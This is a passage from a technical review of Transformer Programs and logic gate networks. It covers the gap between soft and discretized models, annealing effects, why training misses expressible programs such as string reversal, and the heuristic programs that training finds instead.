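Extraction takes the highest-scoring option for each gate and each predicate row separately, no matter how narrow its lead. A gate with scores of 1.00 and 0.99 produces the same line of code as one with scores of 10 and 0. Adam moves a score by roughly the learning rate when successive gradients are consistent, so a single update can shift it by about 0.05 and reverse a narrow lead. Consecutive updates can therefore give different programs even though the soft model has barely changed.

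### How a soft model can solve a task that its program fails

The discretization gap is the difference in performance between the soft model and the hard model at the same moment of training. A small example shows how large it can get. Suppose an MLP must compute the XOR of two bits, a and b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each bit is a one-hot vector, (1, 0) for 0 and (0, 1) for 1, and the MLP has a single read gate. If the gate gives half its weight to each bit, the inner network receives these inputs:

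| a | b | Input to the network | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (½, ½) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (½, ½) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |

The network can reach 100% accuracy by outputting 1 for (½, ½) and 0 otherwise. Once the gate selects a, (½, ½) never occurs, so the network always outputs 0 and is right for two of the four pairs. No other table would do better, because a alone carries no information about the XOR.

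Gumbel noise makes the blend uneven, but at high temperatures it does little to prevent this solution. Suppose the gate's two scores are equal and the network answers 1 whenever both coordinates are at least 0.1. It then computes XOR correctly in every draw that gives neither bit more than 90% of the weight, and gets half the pairs right in the others. With all scores and weights held fixed, its average accuracy depends on the temperature as follows:

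| Temperature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 51% |

Annealing alone can ruin a soft solution. But the loss then rises while the model is still training, so gradient descent has a chance to find a discrete solution, if one exists.

The models of Friedman and colleagues can compute the XOR of a and b as a discrete program, because their MLPs have two gates and can read a through one and b through the other. But if both gates hold the same blend of a and b, the soft model already has a loss near zero, so the gradient does little to make the gates differ.

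Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, separates these cases for a related kind of model. Each neuron in a logic gate network applies one of 16 Boolean functions, such as AND or XOR, to two inputs. Training uses a weighted mixture of the 16, and an argmax picks one of them afterwards. Gerlach splits the distance between the extracted network and the best possible discrete network into three gaps. Applied to the error rates in the XOR example, they are:

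| Gap | Definition | One gate | Two gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | trained soft model − best soft model | 0 | 0 |
| Relaxation | best soft model − best program | −50 points | 0 |
| Discretization | extracted program − trained soft model | +50 points | +50 points |
| Sum | extracted program − best program | 0 | +50 points |

The discretization gap is the same in both columns, but for different reasons. With one gate, no program could do better than the extracted one, and the soft model did better only because it could blend. With two gates, a perfect program exists, but training did not find it. A large gap therefore proves that the soft model relied on something the program lacks, but it doesn't prove that a better program was available.

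### Addition: two different losses

Lee and colleagues observed a gap of this kind in a model trained on addition for 500 epochs, with four layers of 24 heads and 8 MLPs each:

| Epoch | Model | Score | Positions that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | soft model | 90.50% | answer digits and filler |
| 71 | extracted program | 14.16% | answer digits only |
| 500 | final model | 56.12% | answer digits and filler |

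The difference in scoring can't explain the drop at epoch 71, because counting only the digits and ignoring the filler would not have lowered the soft model's score on the same examples. The comparison is still not exact, since Lee and colleagues ran the program on a separate set of 5,000 examples.

The first loss, about 76 points, comes from the conversion. Both models have the same learned scores and weights and differ only in whether the choices are soft or hard. If the run used the standard temperature range, τ was still about 1.3 at epoch 71. Most samples are blends at that temperature, so high accuracy in the soft model is only weak evidence that the corresponding program is accurate.

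The second loss occurred between epoch 71 and epoch 500, when the score fell from 90.50% to 56.12%, probably because later components lost the mixtures of variables they had learned to work with.

The two losses should not be added together, because the program improved greatly in the later epochs, from 14.16% at epoch 71 under the lenient rule to 56.12% for the final model under the strict one. Annealing destroyed much of the soft solution but produced most of the accuracy that survived in discrete form. Stopping at the soft peak would have given a much less accurate program.

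The soft peak also poorly predicted which seed would do best. In the same study, the seed with the best final score, 69.60%, did not have the highest soft peak.

### Double histogram: the same peak, five different endings

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained five double-histogram models that differed only in their seeds. Each had four layers of 16 heads and 8 MLPs, and they trained it for 300 epochs on data with more varied counts than in the baseline. All five soft models reached a sequence accuracy above 99.89% at some point, but their final programs scored very differently:

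| Seed | Final sequence accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13877 | 32.0% |
| 27983 | 92.1% |
| 47389 | 77.3% |
| 51229 | 96.9% |
| 56543 | 100.0% |

The peaks differ by at most 0.11 points, while the final scores differ by up to 68 points. Evidently, a nearly perfect soft model can be close to a perfect program or far from any good one. The fifth seed shows that the architecture can represent a program that passes the whole sampled test, so limited expressiveness does not explain the other four results.

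These figures compare a soft score from early in training with the score of a program from later in training, so they combine the effects of conversion and further training. Separating the two effects would require measuring the hard score throughout each run. If the hard score was already low when the soft score peaked, the model never had a good program, but if it was high and then fell, further training destroyed one.

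### Evidence from logic gate networks

Experiments on logic gate networks help identify the cause of the discretization gap, because researchers have varied the noise and the blending separately. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained such networks to classify small colour images. The standard version uses a softmax without noise. Their version adds Gumbel noise and uses straight-through training, in which the forward pass is discrete, and it reduced the gap by 98%.

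They then tested noise without the straight-through step. This version is the closest to a Transformer Program, which also trains on noisy blends. Its gap was smaller than the standard version's, and adding the straight-through step reduced the gap further but slowed convergence. Noise therefore narrows the gap, and some of the remaining gap comes from letting later layers use blends.

When Yousefi and colleagues increased the depth from 6 to 12 layers, the gap grew in the standard version but stayed small in the version trained with noise and straight-through training. Early layers were the least settled. By the team's measure, 49.81% of the neurons in the standard network were still almost as uncertain as at a random start, compared with none in the other version.

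Yousefi and colleagues explain the effect of noise by its preference for flat regions, where small changes in the scores hardly affect the loss. Averaged over the noise, the loss is approximately

L(softmax(z/τ)) + (π²/12τ²) · tr(H)

Here z is the list of scores, and tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvatures with respect to the scaled scores z/τ. Minimizing the average also penalizes curvature, so replacing soft choices with hard ones should do less damage. However, the approximation leaves out terms of order 1/τ³, which can outweigh the curvature term when τ is below 1. Most of the experiments used τ of 1 or less, so the formula is better support for the general idea than for the size of the effect.

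With straight-through training, the accuracy gap was small at every fixed temperature tested, from 0.01 to 2. This suggests that a high temperature is harmful mainly because it gives later layers blends of options to use. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) avoids blends in its main models by choosing the top option in every forward pass, without noise. Training therefore already runs the final circuit, and conversion can't change its accuracy.

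A soft model and the hard circuit extracted from it can be equally inaccurate, so a gap of zero between their accuracies doesn't make the circuit good. But training with discrete choices does seem to help. On four networks, Gerlach compared choosing gates by argmax at the end of training with fixing all gates partway through and continuing to train. Fixing them early raised final accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points. More careful rules for when to fix each gate gave no consistent further gain.

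The comparison with Transformer Programs has limits. The gaps in these image networks were about one to three points, compared with 76 points in addition. An image network combines the outputs of thousands of gates to choose a class, so individual errors can cancel out, whereas one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. A basic logic gate network also has fixed connections, while a Transformer Program must learn what each component reads.

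### The Discrete Transformer: function first, structure later

Zhang and colleagues tracked how choices changed from soft to hard in their Discrete Transformer, the model that stores single numbers. They lowered the temperature geometrically from 10 to 0.1 over 50 epochs and measured two quantities at each epoch e.

The first, structural agreement, is the share of read gates whose top option is already the one they will have at the final epoch E:

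A(e) = (number of gates with the same top option at e and E) / (number of gates)

If 15 of 20 gates already point to their final variable, A is 0.75. The second quantity, discretization discrepancy, is the loss of the hard model minus the loss of the soft model:

Δ(e) = L_hard(e) − L_soft(e)

On five tasks, the soft loss fell first, and the discrepancy dropped slightly later as agreement approached 1. The delay was clearest on the two harder tasks, which simulate a spring and a freely moving body. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the function with soft choices and then settles on a discrete structure, a transition they regard as robust.

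Agreement compares the model with its own final state, so it ends at 1 in every run, including runs that fail. It covers only the read gates, not the positions that the attention heads select. A discrepancy near zero means that the hard and soft models have similar losses, which may both be high.

Slower annealing helped when the model was larger than necessary. With four layers of four heads and four sub-MLPs, the training loss on the spring task depended on the length of the schedule:

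| Epochs | Training loss |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00369 |
| 50 | 0.00000235 |
| 100 | 0.00000039 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition between redundant components takes time to resolve. But the longer runs also included more updates, so slower cooling may not explain all of the improvement.

### Why one study finds a delay and the other a loss

In both sets of results, the soft model learns the task before the discrete choices settle. Even in the addition run, the program improved greatly after the soft model peaked. The results differ because the Discrete Transformer's hard model caught up with a good soft model, whereas most of Lee and colleagues' models lost accuracy before their soft and hard versions matched.

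Part of the difference comes from which runs the studies show. Zhang and colleagues plot curves for five tasks, and their extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on all of them, so the curves show how successful runs develop but not how often runs fail. Lee and colleagues show all five seeds of a task on which most runs fail.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Adding the last two numbers takes one copying head and a weighted sum, and the spring task follows a short formula with three terms. Few blends are likely to do as well as these simple solutions. In double histogram, the model must count tokens and then compare the counts, so later components depend on earlier choices that are still changing during training.

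The number of choices probably matters too. The models in Zhang and colleagues' main search have at most two layers, three heads per layer and three sub-MLPs per layer, so they have no more than 30 read gates. Each of Lee and colleagues' double-histogram models has 256 read gates and 576 predicate rows. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also extracted accurate programs for three of their easier tasks from models with three layers, each with eight heads and eight sub-MLPs.

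The training recipes differ in ways that could matter most at the end:

| | Discrete Transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|
| Final temperature | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | falls from 0.05 to 0.000001 | 0.05, with no decay described |
| Relaxation | Gumbel-softmax blended with a sparser alternative | Gumbel-softmax |
| Reported score | mean squared error, or accuracy after rounding | every scored position must be right |

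If the learning rate stays at 0.05, the rare large gradients at a temperature of 0.01 can reverse a choice late in training, when other components already depend on it. Zhang and colleagues' decaying learning rate makes such reversals unlikely. These reversals could plausibly explain part of the accuracy lost in double histogram, but neither group has tested this by changing only the learning rate.

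The metric, in the last row, affects how large a failure appears. If annealing breaks one answer position in 20% of the examples, and each answer has seven positions, token accuracy falls by only about 3 points while sequence accuracy falls by 20 points. The average loss could rise only slightly.

### What to monitor during training

The most useful measurement is the hard model's accuracy on validation data, taken at regular intervals and plotted next to the soft model's. The hard model can be extracted at any temperature, so this needs only one more pass through the data with every choice set to its top option. A third curve, for the soft model without Gumbel noise, helps to separate the causes of lost accuracy. If removing the noise restores the accuracy, the sampling caused the loss. If only the hard model loses accuracy, the soft model relies on blends of options.

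Structural agreement requires the final model, so it cannot be measured during training. A substitute is the share of gates and predicate rows whose top option has changed since the previous epoch. Many changes at a low temperature are a warning sign, because the components that read the affected variables have little time left to adapt.

Confident gates are not a reliable sign of a good program. Gerlach proves that a perfect soft network can be almost certain of every choice while the extracted network is still wrong by a fixed amount. In a simple version of the argument, a network adds up the outputs of 100 gates, each with 95% of its weight on 0 and 5% on 1, so the soft total is 5. If the right answer is 5, the soft network is exactly right, but extraction sets every gate to 0 and the total drops to 0. With more gates, each can put even more of its weight on 0 while the soft total stays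 at 5.

This example uses no noise. If each gate were randomly sampled as 0 or 1, the total would vary around 5 with a variance of 4.75, and a squared loss would penalize that variation. Fixing five gates at 1 and the rest at 0 would remove it. Gumbel noise at a low temperature therefore works against solutions like the one in this example, though it doesn't guarantee that training will find the discrete one.

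Gerlach also tested how well two quantities predict the damage from fixing a single gate. One was the gate's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. The other was an estimate from the gradient:

S = average over examples of (∂L/∂a) × (a_hard − a_soft)

Here a_soft is the gate's current output and a_hard is its output when fixed to its top option. A positive S predicts that fixing the gate will raise the loss. Across layers and two types of network, the rank correlation with the measured change in loss was between 0.58 and 0.99 for S and between 0.02 and 0.45 for entropy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

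The estimate works best when the soft and hard outputs are close. Early in training, it is safer to fix one gate at a time and measure the loss directly, which is practical in models with a few hundred gates. This can still miss failures that involve several gates. In the two-gate XOR example, suppose both gates hold the same blend of a and b, and the network outputs 1 whenever at least one of its inputs is a blend of 0 and 1. Fixing either gate alone leaves the accuracy at 100%. Fixing both reduces it to 50%, even if one gate now reads a and the other b, because the network has not learned to handle two definite bits.

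For the same reason, checkpoints have to be chosen by hard accuracy. In the addition run, the checkpoint with the best soft accuracy gave a program that scored 14.16%. Friedman and colleagues avoid this mistake in their named entity experiments by evaluating the discretized model at the end of training. But the last program is not necessarily the run's best, so it is worth saving the checkpoint with the highest hard sequence accuracy on validation data. Choosing the best of 250 checkpoints favours lucky scores, so the selected program needs a final test on examples not used to choose it.

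## Why training misses correct programs that the model could express

Some runs lose a good solution during annealing, while others never get close to one. In the second case, either no setting of the model solves the task or training failed to reach one that does. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish two requirements, expressivity and trainability. A model is expressive enough for a task if some setting of its gates, predicate rows, tables and classifier weights gives the right answer to every allowed input. It is trainable if training finds such a setting and keeps it as the choices become discrete.

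One correct program, whether handwritten or found by training, shows that the model can express a solution. A failed training run doesn't show that the model can't express one, because another seed may succeed. To blame training for a failure, a researcher therefore needs a correct program that the model can express. Friedman and colleagues provide one for reversing a string, then test which parts of it training can find.

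### A three-step program for reversal

The program uses two layers with one attention head each:

```
length = position of the end marker       (head in layer 1)
target = length - own position            (MLP in layer 1)
output = token at the target position     (head in layer 2)
```

On the string abbc, with a start and an end marker, it computes these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
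|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | b | b | c | end |
| Length | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Target | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | end | c | b | b | a | start |

In the first head, every predicate row has the end marker as its target, so every position copies the marker's position number. The MLP then subtracts, and in the second head, each row's target is the position with the same number as the query. The same settings work for every string length the variables can hold.

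### Setting some parts by hand

Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer model to reverse strings, with a vocabulary of 16 and a maximum length of 16. Both figures include special markers, so the strings have at most 14 ordinary tokens, drawn from a set of 13. They divided the solution into five parts: the gates and the predicate matrix of each head, and the gates of the MLP. In each condition, they initialized some of these parts to the correct values and the rest at random, then trained the model for 100 epochs. The MLP's inner network and the final classifier always started at random.

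| Parts started at random | Token accuracy (%), three seeds |
|---|---|
| All five | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| First head's gates | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| First head's predicate matrix | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| MLP's gates | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Second head's gates | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| Second head's predicate matrix | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |

With all five parts random, the programs score better than the about 8% expected from guessing among 13 tokens, but they clearly have not learned to reverse strings. The model can express a correct program, so the failure comes from training.

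Friedman and colleagues conclude that the model succeeds if only the MLP starts at random. Their figures show that it fails if any one of three attention components starts at random, but not if the fourth, the first head's predicate matrix, does. When that matrix started at random, one run reached 99.1%, and the other two scored about the same as the worst run with all components set by hand. Their conclusion that the model fails if even one attention component starts at random is therefore too broad.

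Three seeds are too few to say whether the random matrix did any harm. Runs with it averaged 87.1%, compared with 93.5% when nothing was random, but single runs within each condition differ by about 20 points. The larger differences are more convincing, because no run in the three failing attention conditions scored above 44.1%, while every run in the three better conditions scored at least 78.2%. But if a part made no difference, three runs would still all score below three others by chance one time in 20, so no single row is strong evidence.

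All three MLP runs ended near 95% token accuracy, and none reached 99.9%. If errors were independent, a program with 95% token accuracy would correctly reverse a 14-token string only about half the time. Training found a useful choice of inputs for the MLP, but perhaps not an exact solution.

Accuracy was lowest when four of a model's five parts were correct and only the second head's gates were random. These models did worse than models with no correct parts. Correct parts evidently help little until the rest of the program can use them. They may even hinder training, since the first head starts out copying only the string's length, which gives no information about its tokens.

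### The number of options is not the explanation

Training can fail even where it has few options to choose from. In the first layer, the only categorical variables are the token and the position, so the first head's three gates have just eight possible settings. Two of these work, because the query gate doesn't matter when every predicate row has the same target. Yet all three runs failed when these gates started at random. Training did much better with the head's predicate matrix, which has 16 rows with 16 options each, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible settings.

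A better explanation may be credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many choices caused a change in the loss. The explanation that follows is an interpretation of the table that the experiment did not test.

Training can fix the rows of the first head's predicate matrix one by one, because each row can improve the result independently. Suppose the row for token c gets the right target while the other rows are still wrong. Every position that holds a c then receives the correct length, and the loss falls a little if the MLP can use that length.

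The head's value gate affects all positions at once. If it reads the token instead of the position, the head copies the end marker itself to every position, which gives the MLP no information about the length. The MLP has to learn subtraction while its input switches between position numbers and the marker's code, which share the same coordinates. Until the MLP can subtract, the right gate setting is hardly better than a wrong one. Until the gate settles on one setting, the MLP learns a function that fits a mixture of the two inputs.

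The second head's predicate matrix has a similar problem with the table before it, because both must use the same assignment of categories to positions. The categories that the table returns have no fixed meaning. Category 7 could stand for position 3, as long as row 7 of the predicate matrix has position 3 as its target. There are 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, possible assignments, and all work equally well.

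A simplified calculation shows why agreement is slow to start. Suppose that a position needs the token at position t. Let p_c be the probability that the table returns category c there, and q_c the probability that row c has t as its target. The second head finds the right token with probability

h = Σ_c p_c q_c

The slope of h with respect to the table's score for category c is p_c(q_c − h). If all rows are uniform, every q_c is 1/16 and so is h, so every slope is zero and the gradient doesn't move the table towards any category. A uniform table also gives the rows no useful gradient if all targets are equally common. Small random differences in the starting scores break this tie, but different table entries may then favour conflicting codes. If the predicate matrix is correct from the start, only one category leads to t, and a uniform table has a slope of 1/16 × 15/16, or about 0.06, for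 that category from the first update.

These problems add up when everything starts at random. In a model with only the parts that the program needs, the first head's gates have 8 settings, the MLP's have 9 and the second head's have 64, for 4,608 combinations in total. At least 8 of these, or one in 576, work. With equal starting scores, about five of the roughly 3,100 updates in 100 epochs would sample a working combination. Even in those updates, the predicate rows and the table would still be wrong, so the loss would barely fall and the scores of the right gate settings would rise little.

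Simpler rules lower the loss immediately, so gradient descent tends to move toward them. For example, a single first-layer attention head can reverse all strings of one length by having each position attend to a fixed position. Once other components depend on such rules, the general solution becomes harder to reach.

### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

Training succeeds on the benchmark version of reversal, where the vocabulary size and maximum length are both 8, but the experiment uses a harder version. Friedman and colleagues also compared Transformer Programs with standard transformers as these two values grew from 8 to 16. Both got worse, but the programs did so much faster. In the 2023 results, the gap was more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

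This gap reflects several differences. The standard transformers have fewer restrictions and need no annealing. They also trained for up to about 32,000 updates (100 epochs in batches of 50), compared with about 8,000 for the programs. The researchers could also choose a standard transformer's best epoch by validation accuracy.

In their reproduction, Sochirca and colleagues kept the published model sizes fixed and obtained these token accuracies:

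| Vocabulary size | Maximum length | Reverse | Histogram | Double histogram | Sort | Most-frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 99.74% | 99.95% | 64.11% | 99.98% | 82.07% |
| 8 | 16 | 62.84% | 99.92% | 81.74% | 99.12% | 74.75% |
| 16 | 16 | 42.06% | 99.93% | 71.30% | 88.09% | 53.76% |

Reversal falls the most, although the same three steps solve it in every row. Histogram, which needs one counting head and a classifier, hardly changes. Double histogram shows no clear trend, probably because its results depend heavily on the seed.

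Larger matrices explain only part of the decline. The cardinality k is the larger of the length and the vocabulary size, so it doubles when the length grows to 16. It stays the same when the vocabulary then grows, yet reversal loses another 21 points. Some of this loss occurs because a random guess among ordinary tokens is right 8% of the time with the larger vocabulary, down from 20% with the smaller one.

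Sochirca and colleagues saw the same decline on the training data, which suggests that the models did not fail because they memorized examples instead of learning a rule. Models that had memorized the examples would have scored well on them. Oosterlaar and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens and likewise found that, as the maximum length grew, the models failed to learn reversal even on the training set.

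More data helped in some cases. With a vocabulary of 8 and a length of 16, Sochirca and colleagues raised accuracy on reversal from 41% with 5,000 examples to 78% with 100,000. In the hardest setting, reversal accuracy peaked at 55% with 50,000 examples, and accuracy on most-frequent stayed near 50% at every dataset size. If the number of epochs stayed at 250, using twenty times as many examples also meant twenty times as many updates and much slower annealing. Since the models were failing on their training data, the longer training may have mattered more than the variety of examples.

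### What correct programs cost

Lee and colleagues wrote reference programs by hand for seven tasks, using the same kinds of components. V is the number of ordinary symbols and n is the number of digits in each number to be added.

| Task | Layers | Categorical heads per layer | Numerical heads per layer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 | count equal tokens |
| Reverse | 2 | 1 | 0 | find the end, compute the mirror position, copy |
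| Sort | 3 | 0 | V | count each value, add up the counts, look up the answer |
| Dyck-1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | track the balance and match brackets |
| Dyck-2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | the same with two bracket types |
| Addition | n + 2 | 1 | 0 | pass carries from column to column |
| Most-frequent | 2 | V | V | find counts and first positions, then use one large table |

The programs show what size is sufficient, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that these programs are the smallest possible. For sorting, Oosterlaar and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on sampled test data with one layer, although a perfect score on a sample doesn't guarantee that the program is correct.

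Addition needs more layers for longer numbers because a carry can travel through several columns. A column generates a carry if its digits add to 10 or more, and blocks one if they add to 8 or less. If they add to 9, it passes on any carry from the column to its right. In 57 + 48, the right column generates a carry and the left column, 5 + 4, passes it on, which gives 105. The reference program uses n layers to pass carries and two more to prepare the columns and combine the results.

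Two-digit addition therefore takes four layers. The best baseline model for addition also had four, but it got 2.73% of complete answers right, and three of its five seeds scored zero. After Lee and colleagues changed the mix of number lengths, requested more training examples and widened the model's variables from 13 to 16 values, a model with the same numbers of layers, heads and MLPs reached 58.48%. Too little depth was therefore not the reason for the original score. However, the reference program pads its numbers to a fixed width and the learned task does not, so the comparison doesn't prove that the trained model could represent a perfect solution.

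There is weaker evidence that the models could express a correct program for most-frequent. The reference program's table takes as input the count and first position of every symbol, along with the requested rank. With six symbols, that makes 13 inputs, while the MLPs in the usual trained models have two. The table has roughly N^V entries for maximum length N and V symbols. This is manageable for eight positions and six symbols, but doubling both would raise it to about 3 × 10¹⁴ entries. A correct program exists for small inputs if the table can be large enough, but nobody has published one that fits the models researchers have trained on this task.

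### Six layers did not solve the bracket tasks

The bracket tasks allow a more direct test of whether depth was the problem. The baseline search had stopped at four layers, while the reference programs use six. Lee and colleagues therefore trained six-layer models, each with 16 heads and 8 MLPs per layer, for 251 epochs. They measured sequence accuracy on 2,000 test strings:

| Task | Best of the baseline search | Six layers, worst of five seeds | Six layers, median | Six layers, best |
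|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 98.60% | 90.15% | 96.05% | 97.55% |
| Dyck-2 | 95.75% | 81.90% | 86.50% | 96.50% |

On Dyck-1, no six-layer model matched the best four-layer model. On Dyck-2, one of the five six-layer models beat the best two-layer model by 0.75 points, and the other four were worse. Each baseline score is the best of 240 models, while only five six-layer models were trained per task, so these results don't show that the extra layers hurt performance.

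The result shows that training can fail to find a known solution even when the model has enough layers and heads for it. Each model had eight categorical and eight numerical heads per layer, more than the reference programs use. But Lee and colleagues caution that the variables and tables must also be large enough, so a model with enough layers and heads may still be unable to express the solution.

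### Are the restricted modules to blame?

Friedman and colleagues think optimization is the main obstacle, because they can write perfect programs for many tasks that their method fails to learn. They also acknowledge that their modules may be less expressive than those of standard transformers. Theoretical work has shown such a difference for hard attention, where each position selects a single other position.

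*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of theoretical results, attributes the failures of transformers on discrete reasoning to fundamental properties of their architecture, not merely to training or data. This argument is relevant to tasks such as addition, where the known program needs more layers as the numbers get longer. It can't explain the failure on reversal, because a two-layer program exists for the lengths the models were trained on.

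The modules can also make a task harder to learn without making it impossible. A hand-written RASP program solves Dyck-1 in two layers, and another solves Dyck-2 in three using score-based attention. The reference Transformer Programs use six layers. If the modules' restrictions make a solution longer, training has to coordinate more choices that are useless separately. Numerical attention shortens the solution to histogram by replacing a combination of many heads and tables with a single counting head. The modules therefore affect both expressiveness and trainability, so a failure can be due partly to what the model can't express and partly to what training can't find.

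Results from the Discrete Transformer suggest that discrete choices alone do not prevent reliable training. Zhang and colleagues report that the model converges to almost zero error once it has the minimum parts for a task. To add the last two numbers, for example, it needs at least one head that can fetch the previous number. Many of their tasks require few dependent steps, unlike reversal, where the second head relies on a table that relies on the first head. Training did not find the two sequential operations that their two-input model needed to compute the parity of three bits.

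A different search method could help show whether a model fails at a task because its modules cannot express a solution or because training does not find one. Jiang, Hague and colleagues, in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, learn programs from examples by local search, which makes small changes to a candidate program and needs no gradient. Their programs are written in C-RASP, a related language, so their results do not transfer directly. But a similar search could run on the gates, predicate rows and tables of a Transformer Program with its size unchanged. If it solved a task that Gumbel-softmax training repeatedly fails to solve, the training method would be at fault. If both failed, the cause would remain unknown.

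## Which programs training finds instead

Training can miss the short program for a task and still find another program with token accuracy above 99%. Friedman and colleagues analyzed one such program for sorting. It has two layers with four heads each and about 300 lines of code, not counting the classifier weights. It relies on many partial rules, each of which shifts the classifier's scores a little.

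### Sorting by hints

One of its heads is the worked example from the discussion of categorical attention. At positions 1 and 2, the head looks for a 1 to copy, and at positions 3 to 6 it looks for a 4. A copied 1 raises the classifier's score for the answer 1, and a copied 4 raises its score for 4, so the head makes a 1 more likely near the start of the answer and a 4 more likely near the end.

How good a hint this is depends on the position. For strings of six random digits from 0 to 4, we can calculate how often the copied digit is the right answer:

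| Position in the answer | Digit the head copies | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% |

A 4 anywhere in the string determines the output at the last position but gives very little information about the output at the third. Yet the classifier gives a copied 4 the same weight at all four positions. Its separate weights on the position variable can lower the score for 4 at position 3, but the rest of the correction has to come from other heads.

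Friedman and colleagues used a Python debugger to find one of the more elaborate parts of the program, a pair of heads in successive layers that carries a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. They describe the learned solutions as a mixture of brittle heuristics and sensible strategies, and suggest reading the larger programs as collections of separate features rather than as one algorithm.

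Because the classifier adds everything up, a program can get an answer wrong although the component that tips the balance has computed its value correctly. Lee and colleagues traced such a case in a program for the most-frequent task. On the input 1343444, the answer should be 431, but the program returned 441. At the second position, a numerical head correctly counted four 4s. The classifier then multiplied this count by its learned weights, with the following effect on the scores:

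| Contribution | Answer 3 (right) | Answer 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the right answer leads by about 0.1. The count lowers both scores, but it lowers the right one by far more.

Lee and colleagues trained a second program on data with more ties, and it returned 411 for the same input. A correct count again reversed the order of the right answer and a wrong one. The winning answer, 1, scored only 0.005 points above 4 and almost 5 points above the right answer, so changing one weight slightly would have produced a different wrong answer.

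### Rules tied to positions

First-layer categorical heads mostly compare positions and usually read the token as their value. In higher layers, position is still the most common key, but values more often come from earlier heads. Numerical heads rely less on position and more on tokens and the outputs of earlier components. Friedman and colleagues collected these statistics from one program per task, each with three layers and eight heads per layer.

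Each position has its own predicate row, so a rule based on position can have gaps. If training strings never reach position 12, the row for query position 12 receives no gradient and keeps its random starting scores. A rule that matches equal tokens has no such gap. This difference may explain some results on longer strings. Oosterlaar and colleagues trained programs on strings of up to n tokens and, for most tasks, tested them on strings of n+1 to n+10 tokens. Programs for Histogram did about as well on the longer strings as on the training data. Programs for other tasks generally did worse, though the drop was often smaller when n was larger. The team credits the one-hot position encoding for the partial success, but with that encoding, rows for positions that never occur in training still stay untrained.

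*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* reports that ordinary transformers that work on inputs longer than those in their training data can often be reduced to short programs that keep over 90% of the original performance. Models of similar size that fail on longer inputs are harder to reduce this way. The program recovered for sorting depends mainly on one attention operation, which favours the smallest number larger than the query. When the query is the last number written, this operation picks out the next number in the sorted output.

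Because a Transformer Program always converts to code, successful conversion is no evidence that it has learned a simple algorithm. The length of the code is a better clue to how simple the algorithm is.

### How large the programs are

Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP solutions for both sorting and reversal with two layers and one head. The best learned programs for these tasks have three layers and eight heads per layer. The next table gives each program's size as layers / heads per layer / MLPs per layer, and its length in lines. It also lists the best size from the wider search by Oosterlaar and colleagues.

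| Task | Size | Lines before pruning | Lines after | Best size in wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3 / 8 / 2 | 1,893 | 713 | 4 / 16 / 2 |
| Histogram | 1 / 4 / 2 | 324 | 160 | 1 / 2 / 2 |
| Double histogram | 3 / 4 / 2 | 1,309 | 423 | 2 / 8 / 8 |
| Sort | 3 / 8 / 4 | 1,503 | 635 | 1 / 8 / 4 |
| Most-frequent | 3 / 8 / 4 | 1,880 | 666 | 4 / 16 / 8 |
| Dyck-1 | 3 / 8 / 2 | 9,975 | 892 | 3 / 16 / 8 |
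| Dyck-2 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 5,406 | 733 | 4 / 4 / 4 |

Pruning, which doesn't change any output, removes about half the lines for histogram and 91% for Dyck-1. The bracket programs are so long before pruning partly because k is 16 instead of 8, which makes each categorical lookup table four times as large.

These sizes don't show how large a program a task needs. Both searches rank models by validation accuracy and don't penalize extra parts, so a larger model wins even if it is only 0.01 points more accurate. In sorting, the one-layer model from the wider search and Friedman and colleagues' best categorical-only program (three layers with two heads each) both scored slightly higher than the larger program in the table.

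Even the shorter programs are hard to read. Oosterlaar and colleagues found the logic of the 300-line sorting program difficult to follow, and they could draw no firm conclusions from the programs they trained themselves. They added that more experience with RASP might have helped.

### What the best seed hides

Lee and colleagues searched more widely than Friedman and colleagues had. They combined one to four layers with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 MLPs per layer. This gives 48 configurations, and with five seeds for each on nine tasks, they trained 2,160 models. For the less reliable tasks, they report how much sequence accuracy varied between seeds:

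| Task | Lowest seed | Highest seed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with hints | 24.0% | 39.7% |
| Most-frequent | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Addition | 0% (three of five seeds) | 2.73% |

Lee and colleagues report a score of 16.45% for their selected most-frequent model, below the highest score among its seeds. They selected the model by token accuracy, and evidently a different seed got the most answers entirely right.

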